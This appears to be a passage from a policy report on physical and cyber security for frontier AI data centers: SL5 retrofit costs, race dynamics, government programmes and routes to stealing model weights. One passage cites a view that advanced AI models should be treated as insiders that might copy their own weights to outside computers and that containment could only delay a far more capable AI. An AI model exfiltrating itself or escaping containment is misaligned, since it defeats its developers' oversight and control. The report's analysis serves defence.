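IAPS says that including security features from the start is simpler, cheaper and sometimes necessary. It interviewed or heard from 21 experts, but its summary gives no cost comparison. Thiergart and colleagues say that companies can't add secure buildings, suitable hardware or the necessary organization at short notice. They are practitioners giving their judgment and, like IAPS, they haven't tested it on a data hall. The closest practical evidence comes from SCIFs in offices, where retrofitting can cost more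 than rebuilding.

The parts differ so much that a general rule isn't very useful.

| Part | Can a company add it later? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, searches and vetting | Yes | Waiting for clearances |
| Fence sensors, cameras and mantraps | Mostly | Builders working close to running halls |
| Shielding around groups of racks | Perhaps | Nobody has built MIRI's design |
| Continuous walls and shielded openings for pipes and cables | Only with the hall closed | Lost computing time |
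| Tamper-resistant accelerators | Only by replacing the chips | Years of development |
| Distance from a public road | No | The land is already chosen |
| Trust in the people who built the walls | No | A later search may miss a hidden device |

The choice of country is just as hard to undo. Brookings warns that today's investments in overseas sites could create dependencies that are costly or impossible to reverse.

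Thiergart and colleagues write that companies can't influence a chip's design once the manufacturer has settled its architecture, so the deadline for accelerators comes long before construction.

#### Paying for the option

A company that doesn't yet know whether it will need SL5 can still prepare for it. On the low estimate, sealed walls and suitable openings without radio shielding add about $124 million to the cost of a hall. Suppose the same work costs as much later but also closes the hall for six months, which adds $400 million in idle chips. Preparing the hall now is then cheaper on average if the chance of needing it is above

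124 / (124 + 400) = 24%

With radio shielding and a large overrun, the extra cost is $393 million, and the chance would have to be about 50%. A company that expects to train models worth stealing might well accept the first bet for all its halls but the second for only a few.

It could also wait until the chips need replacing. IFP puts the life of AI hardware at about four years, so halls that opened in 2025 and 2026 would be due for new chips around 2029 or 2030. The old chips would be worth much less by then, and the halls would have to close for some of the work anyway. But waiting that long would miss the Task Force's target.

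A company could build its enclave in a later building at a working campus and leave the older halls as they are. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists a further data center building at Abilene, with work planned from April 2026 to June 2027. It costs $180 million for about 126,000 square feet, or roughly $1,420 per square foot. With an addition like this, builders would work beside running halls for another year.

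### Would the careful company lose the race?

AI companies compete to build more powerful models, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that any company that invests enough to stop China's best hackers risks falling behind. The company would bear the delay itself, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on others. In his SL5 proposal for IFP, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, which would not affect the developer's peacetime profits.

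A delay at every American company could be worse than a delay at one if it gave authoritarian governments a lead in AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that these governments would use a lead for repression and military dominance, and that their habit of hiding failures would make catastrophic accidents more likely.

But theft can wipe out a lead too. Suppose a company is eight months ahead of a foreign rival and has a 50% chance of losing its best model to that rival. Its expected lead is four months, so perfect protection would be worth up to four months of delay. If protection only cut the risk to 25%, it would be worth about two and a half months. This calculation somewhat overstates the case for security, because a thief with the weights still needs accelerators to use them and engineers to build the next model.

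It also does not address domestic rivals, who would overtake the careful company without stealing anything. A rule that applied to every US company would solve that problem, but the most relevant federal document, SP 800-239 by Guo and Tomlinson, is a draft, is voluntary for private companies, and does not cover buildings.

#### Special compute zones

In early 2025, the Institute for Progress proposed that the government help companies build faster in exchange for security measures. The government would set up "Special Compute Zones" where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, for example on federal land or beside nuclear plants and retiring coal plants. Earlier in the same series, the institute had argued that staying ahead in AI would probably require the ability to build clusters of this size within five years.

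Much of the plan relies on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry to meet defense needs. Suppliers of gas turbines, transformers and switchgear would have to fill data center orders first. Federal loans under the same law would come with security conditions, as federal money for chip factories did. Companies that received that money had to show how they would protect their manufacturing secrets, and the government can reclaim it if they break the terms. The government would also shorten environmental reviews.

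In return, companies would have to protect their hardware, networks, staff and supply chains against the most sophisticated attackers. IFP lists seven existing standards and programs but acknowledges they are incomplete. None of them covers how to build a shielded data hall. IFP also wants federal agencies to help design secure sites, test them with mock attacks, screen staff and guard shipments, which would fill several gaps that companies can't fill alone.

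Faster permits could be worth a lot. *Compute in America* (Datta 2025) describes the Cardinal-Hickory Creek power line, which entered the regulatory process in 2014 and had its main approvals by 2020, but lawsuits delayed its completion until 2024. If a zone saved a company six months and security work added three, the company would open three months earlier than a rival outside the zone.

Companies can often get power without the government's bargain, which weakens it. In Ohio, the developer SB Energy plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines for a campus that OpenAI has leased for 20 years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). w.media's *NVIDIA, OpenAI and SB Energy plan 4.25 GW AI Data Center campus* (2026) reports that the first phase would provide 4.25 gigawatts of IT power. Once a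 project this large has its land, permits and power, the government has little left to offer in exchange for stronger physical security.

The legal shortcut is also uncertain. IFP thinks the Defense Production Act might allow projects to skip some environmental reviews, but notes that projects under the act have always gone through them. A lawsuit over skipping the reviews could delay a project by as much time as skipping them saved.

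Some federal land would suit AI data centers. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) ranks Pantex, the guarded warhead plant in Texas, among the three most promising of 22 locations for powering them.

#### The two-to-three-year sprint

Nevo's 2025 proposal is meant to avoid the race problem by developing SL5 protection without requiring anyone to use it yet. The White House would coordinate two to three years of work on hardware, software, staff, facilities and joint security operations. Nevo argues that having the tools ready doesn't in itself slow AI progress, and that the government could later require or reward their use.

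The work on facilities has three steps. Federal agencies would first study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, including whether they could retrofit existing government or commercial buildings. They would then build small pilot sites that only run finished models. Agencies would use these sites to train staff, serve government users and, in an emergency, house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Finally, the government would build and own full-scale sites, which private partners would help operate, much like the national laboratories.

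Nevo estimates that the last step would cost tens of billions of dollars. Protection adds at most 20% to the cost of the example campus, so by that figure most of the money would pay for an ordinary data center. If companies would have built the same computing power anyway, the program's extra cost would be much smaller than the total.

The schedule looks optimistic. In August 2026, about a year after the proposal, RAND was still recommending that others begin detailed design and prototyping of its small secure facility. RAND had started its study of the facility on its own initiative and funded it with philanthropic support and its own income. If a pilot took until the end of 2027 and a full-scale site took another two years, the first full-scale site would open around the end of 2029. That would just meet the Task Force's target, provided the builders needed no time to learn from the pilot.

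The sprint also wouldn't remove the race problem when a company had to switch the protection on. A ready-made design would shorten the delay, but the company would still have to close the halls, move the work and accept slower research. Nevo recommends quarterly live mock attacks by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA, followed by fast repairs of any weaknesses they expose. The attacks and repairs could also interrupt work.

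### What developers have promised

Nevo found in 2025 that leading companies' public commitments fell far short of SL5. Google DeepMind planned to reach only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI's policy included no specific security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have changed their plans since then.

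In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a related pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change adopts the race argument as company policy and makes Anthropic less likely to hold back a model while it waits for a secure hall.

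Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI paused training of its latest models the same month, the Associated Press reported.

There is no clear sign that either step changed construction schedules. In November, Epoch AI still projected that the five largest planned campuses would be finished in 2027 or 2028. The Fairwater delay could have started at any time in the previous year, and Epoch AI doesn't link it to safety. OpenAI announced its 20-year lease in Ohio on August 17, one day before it disclosed an earlier two-week pause in some of its training.

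A company has little reason to stop building during a training pause, because it can use the accelerators to serve customers with older models. If the chips were idle, the pause would be the cheapest time to close a hall and shield it, but only for a company that already had the drawings, materials and vetted crew.

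## Whether physical protection is the limiting factor

Whether physical protection is the limiting factor in security against states depends on whether "limiting" means the most expensive part of the defense, the slowest, or the weakest, which an attacker would choose. Even if a company paid for every wall, guard and escort, someone who never came near the campus could still steal its model.

### Expensive, slow or weak

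Strict physical protection for the whole example campus would cost $275 million to $2.2 billion a year. Isolating the protected machines from outside networks could cost more, because the SL5 draft bars a company from offering its protected models to the public. The campus must earn about $6.5 billion a year to break even. If half of the campus would otherwise have served customers with a protected model, isolation would put about $3.3 billion in revenue a year at risk. The company could recover some of that by selling access to weaker models.

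The slowest part is probably the tamper-resistant accelerator, followed by the buildings and then the vetting of staff.

The weakest part matters most to an attacker. If several independent routes lead to the weights, the chance that at least one of them works is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where each *p* is the chance of success on one route. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a 30% chance of success by physical means. The table compares a company with weak defenses elsewhere (50% for networks, 40% for insiders and 20% for suppliers) with one that has cut each of these to 5%.

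| Other defenses | Physical route at 30% | Physical route closed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 83% | 76% |
| Strong | 40% | 14% |

Physical protection becomes more valuable as the other defenses improve. Closing the physical route lowers the attacker's chance of success by 7 percentage points in the first row and 26 in the second. In the first row, an attacker with only one attempt would use the network, so even perfect physical protection would make no difference.

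Real attack routes overlap more than this. A bribed employee may need to carry a drive past a guard, for example, so good exit searches also make insiders less useful to an attacker.

### What RAND's experts thought attackers could do

For each of the 38 ways to reach model weights, RAND's experts scored each class of attacker from 1 to 5 on how likely a single operation would be to succeed. RAND treated any score above 1 as feasible. Eight of the 38 were feasible only for the two classes that include states, so a company used to fighting criminals may never have prepared for those eight.

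The scores assume the victim is an average technology company with basic SL1 security, plus whatever defense the method is meant to defeat. They therefore don't show which route would be weakest at a hardened campus. The security levels, which RAND based partly on these scores, give a rough idea of who can use each route.

| Route | Methods | Where the main defenses start | If the walls were perfect |
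|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws, stolen logins and other digital intrusion | 15 | SL1: software updates and secure logins | Open |
| The AI model and its software | 5 | SL2: training the model to resist attacks | Open |
| Suppliers | 3 | SL1 for software, SL3 for hardware | Open |
| Recruited or planted insiders | 5 | SL3: an insider-threat program | Partly open |
| Physical access | 7 | SL2: guards | Closed on the campus |
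| Stray signals, wiretaps and isolated networks | 3 | SL4: basic shielding | Mostly closed |

Perfect physical protection of a campus would block six of the seven physical methods, all but the one that targets devices kept elsewhere. It would also stop stray signals and wiretaps on the site. The other 30 methods would remain. That count is a poor measure of risk, since one easy method can matter more than ten hard ones, but it shows how much of the defense lies outside physical protection.

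### What gets past perfect walls

Suppose that no unauthorized person could enter the example campus, no drive could leave it and no signal could pass through its walls.

#### Networks and software

A thief could still break in through the network. In 2024, RAND believed that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

One reason is that states collect software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Such a flaw stays secret for an average of 6.9 years after a developer of attack tools first finds it, according to earlier RAND research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. A foreign service could therefore use a flaw it found in 2020 against a campus that opened in 2026. It could also use the same flaw against many targets with little extra effort, whereas every break-in puts agents at risk of arrest.

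AI may be making cyberattacks easier. Lisa Thiergart mentioned in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. Models have improved since then. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) says that criminals and state-linked groups are using AI tools to help with cyberattacks. Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws, but they have to install each fix before an attacker uses the flaw.

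A cap on outgoing data could limit the damage, but RAND's experts argued heatedly over it. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. The two sides may have had different systems in mind, because a cap that suits an isolated research network could make a public chatbot unusable.

#### Insiders

Someone with legitimate access doesn't have to break in. RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a significant risk but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the company cut that number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or impractical. If physical access to the racks counted as access to the weights, the example campus's 98 technicians alone would exceed the low tens.

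RAND recommends software that lets researchers use a model without being able to copy its weights. That works well against a dishonest researcher, but less well against a technician who can open the machine.

Thiergart argues in *Security* that companies should also treat advanced AI models as insiders. A model that tried to copy itself to an outside computer would already be inside the facility, so only network controls could stop it. She thinks strong containment could delay an AI far more capable than people but could not hold it indefinitely.

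#### Equipment from outside

A sealed hall can contain equipment that someone tampered with before delivery. IAPS considers Chinese-made components especially risky but warns that parts from other countries may not be safe either.

The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought tampering with hardware was much harder for weak attackers than tampering with software, because it requires physical access, contacts at a manufacturer or a long-running operation. An intelligence service can meet those requirements. The experts thought even amateurs could tamper with the open-source software that AI developers rely on.

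Walls that blocked all radio signals would stop a hidden device planted through the supply chain from sending out weights by radio, but not from breaking the machine. The supply chain is therefore a bigger gap in protection against sabotage than against theft.

#### Research ideas

Even perfect physical security at a campus would protect research secrets less than it would protect other assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They listed 44 ways to steal research ideas. Six of these were not in the framework for model weights, such as observing a screen or drawing information out of someone in conversation.

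The specialists were most worried about human spies and careless talk. They thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, badly configured systems and exposed passwords. Participants said someone could give away an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in casual conversation at a party.

At the highest level of protection for ideas, researchers would work in several separate shielded facilities, might have to live on site, and could not belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups. These measures apply to the people who know the ideas, and those people may work hundreds of miles from the accelerators. In *Security*, Thiergart doubts that companies could persuade their best engineers to move to the desert.

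### Where AI companies stand

Thiergart estimated in *Security* that most leading AI companies were just completing SL2 and moving into SL3. A few might have begun some SL4 measures, while others were much further behind. She based this on her contact with the companies, none of which had published enough for others to check it.

The estimate is also well over a year old, and there seems to be no newer public estimate of the same kind. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that many AI developers had probably adopted the measures in the two lowest security levels for research ideas, or should want to. They described the third level as achievable but did not say that any company had reached it.

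If Thiergart's estimate is still roughly right, better physical security is not the most urgent need. A company with SL5 physical security and SL2 software security is still at SL2 overall. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

The 21 experts who advised IAPS suggest something similar. IAPS looked for urgent problems that are specific to AI hardware, require a state's abilities to exploit, and fall between the responsibilities of several companies. It named three neglected types of attack: reading signals from hardware, tampering with equipment before installation, and sending stolen weights out of the site. Shielded walls help mainly with the first, for which IAPS recommends research on hardening the chips.

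IAPS's list leaves out guards and fences, but that doesn't mean they are good enough. IAPS was looking for neglected problems, and guarding a building is an established trade. Its experts also came from cyber and hardware security, so they may have had less to say about an armed break-in.

The answers Brass-Gershovich and colleagues received clearly depended on the experts' backgrounds. Some traditional cybersecurity experts questioned whether shielding and soundproofing were necessary or worth the cost, while most experts from intelligence considered them essential against states. The intelligence experts may know of secret cases that justify the expense, or they may simply be used to working in such buildings.

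The SL5 Task Force's list of open questions also suggests that physical protection may not be the limiting factor. The Task Force highlights three uncertainties with major consequences for the design: whether private vetting is enough, whether software can reliably detect malicious content in incoming data, and whether long-distance network links can be made safe. None of these is about walls or guards. Physical security has the most entries in the longer list that follows, with 5 of 14, but several are about how much shielding or separation to require. A company could settle such questions by overbuilding, whereas money alone can't solve a research problem like detecting malicious content.

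### How known thefts happened

Known thefts from technology companies mostly involved hackers or people with legitimate access. The table combines examples from RAND, IAPS and *Security*.

| When | Victim | What the thief took or leaked | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | Google and other US companies | Trade secrets | Targeted phishing |
| 2022 | Microsoft | Source code | Stolen account access |
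| 2022 | LastPass, a password manager | Customer data | A software flaw on an employee's home computer |
| 2022–2023 | Google | More than 500 documents | An employee |
| 2023 | Meta | Model weights | Probably someone with approved access |
| 2023 | OpenAI | Details from internal discussions | A hacker |
| 2024 | Mistral, a French AI company | Model weights | A customer's employee |

None of these cases required anyone to break into a data center. US prosecutors say the Google engineer uploaded the documents to a personal cloud account, in which case searching his bag would not have revealed the theft. Thiergart says instead that he walked out of the front door with them. In the LastPass case, the maker of the exploited software had released a fix more than two years earlier.

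The two cases involving weights were leaks by people outside the company who seem to have had permission to use the model. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights.

Sabotage can be physical or digital. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers, while the attack on French supermarkets came through the network. Physical protection matters more to a company that mainly fears an outage than to one that mainly fears theft.

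The list of thefts is a weak guide to what states do. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Companies can also choose not to disclose the breaches they find. IAPS notes that OpenAI didn't report its 2023 breach to the authorities because it believed the hacker had acted alone and had no link to a foreign government.

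Attackers also had little reason to try anything harder. If a phishing email works, a foreign intelligence service doesn't need to recruit a technician or hide a device in a wall. The lack of known break-ins is therefore better evidence that the other routes were easy than that the buildings would withstand an attack.

### The case that physical work does limit security

The best argument for working on buildings now is that they could take longer to secure than computer systems. A company might fix its passwords in a month and its network in a year, but still have data halls with inadequate walls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that isolated, hardened facilities can take years because they need specialized construction, strict approval and possibly government help. Bengio and colleagues also expect securing facilities and supply chains to take years.

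RAND's advice fits this argument. It generally recommends completing one security level before investing in the next, but a company that needs to move up several levels within a few years should identify the slow measures early and work on them in parallel. Such a company could reasonably order shielded walls while its software was still at SL2, even though the walls would add little protection at first.

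A second argument is that the makers of current chips assume no attacker can touch them, so walls and guards have to keep attackers away. Gekker and colleagues expect that secure hardware modules for model weights could greatly reduce the number of places open to attack. Until such modules exist, weak physical protection can make even good encryption ineffective.

Neither argument shows that physical protection is the main obstacle today. To show that buildings are the slowest part, IAPS, the SL5 Task Force, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would need a realistic schedule for a whole campus in which the chips, software and staff are ready before the buildings. Nobody seems to have published one. If suitable accelerators arrive later than the buildings, faster construction won't achieve SL5 any sooner.

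The cybersecurity experts who doubt the value of shielding could test their view by measuring how much information leaks from a working AI hall. If an attacker at the fence could recover only useless fragments, a company could save billions on enclosures. The intelligence experts would need to show that an attacker could recover useful information, or at least have the government confirm that foreign services spy on similar buildings this way.

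Finding the weakest route would take a different kind of test, in which outside teams try to steal the weights by any route they choose. If they kept succeeding through networks and stolen accounts, the company would know where to spend next. Such tests would probably understate the risk from other routes, because a hired team can't blackmail a technician or spend five years placing a spy. RAND's security levels include separate tests for some of these gaps. Starting at SL3, testers try to get into the building, and starting at SL4, employees' integrity is checked occasionally.
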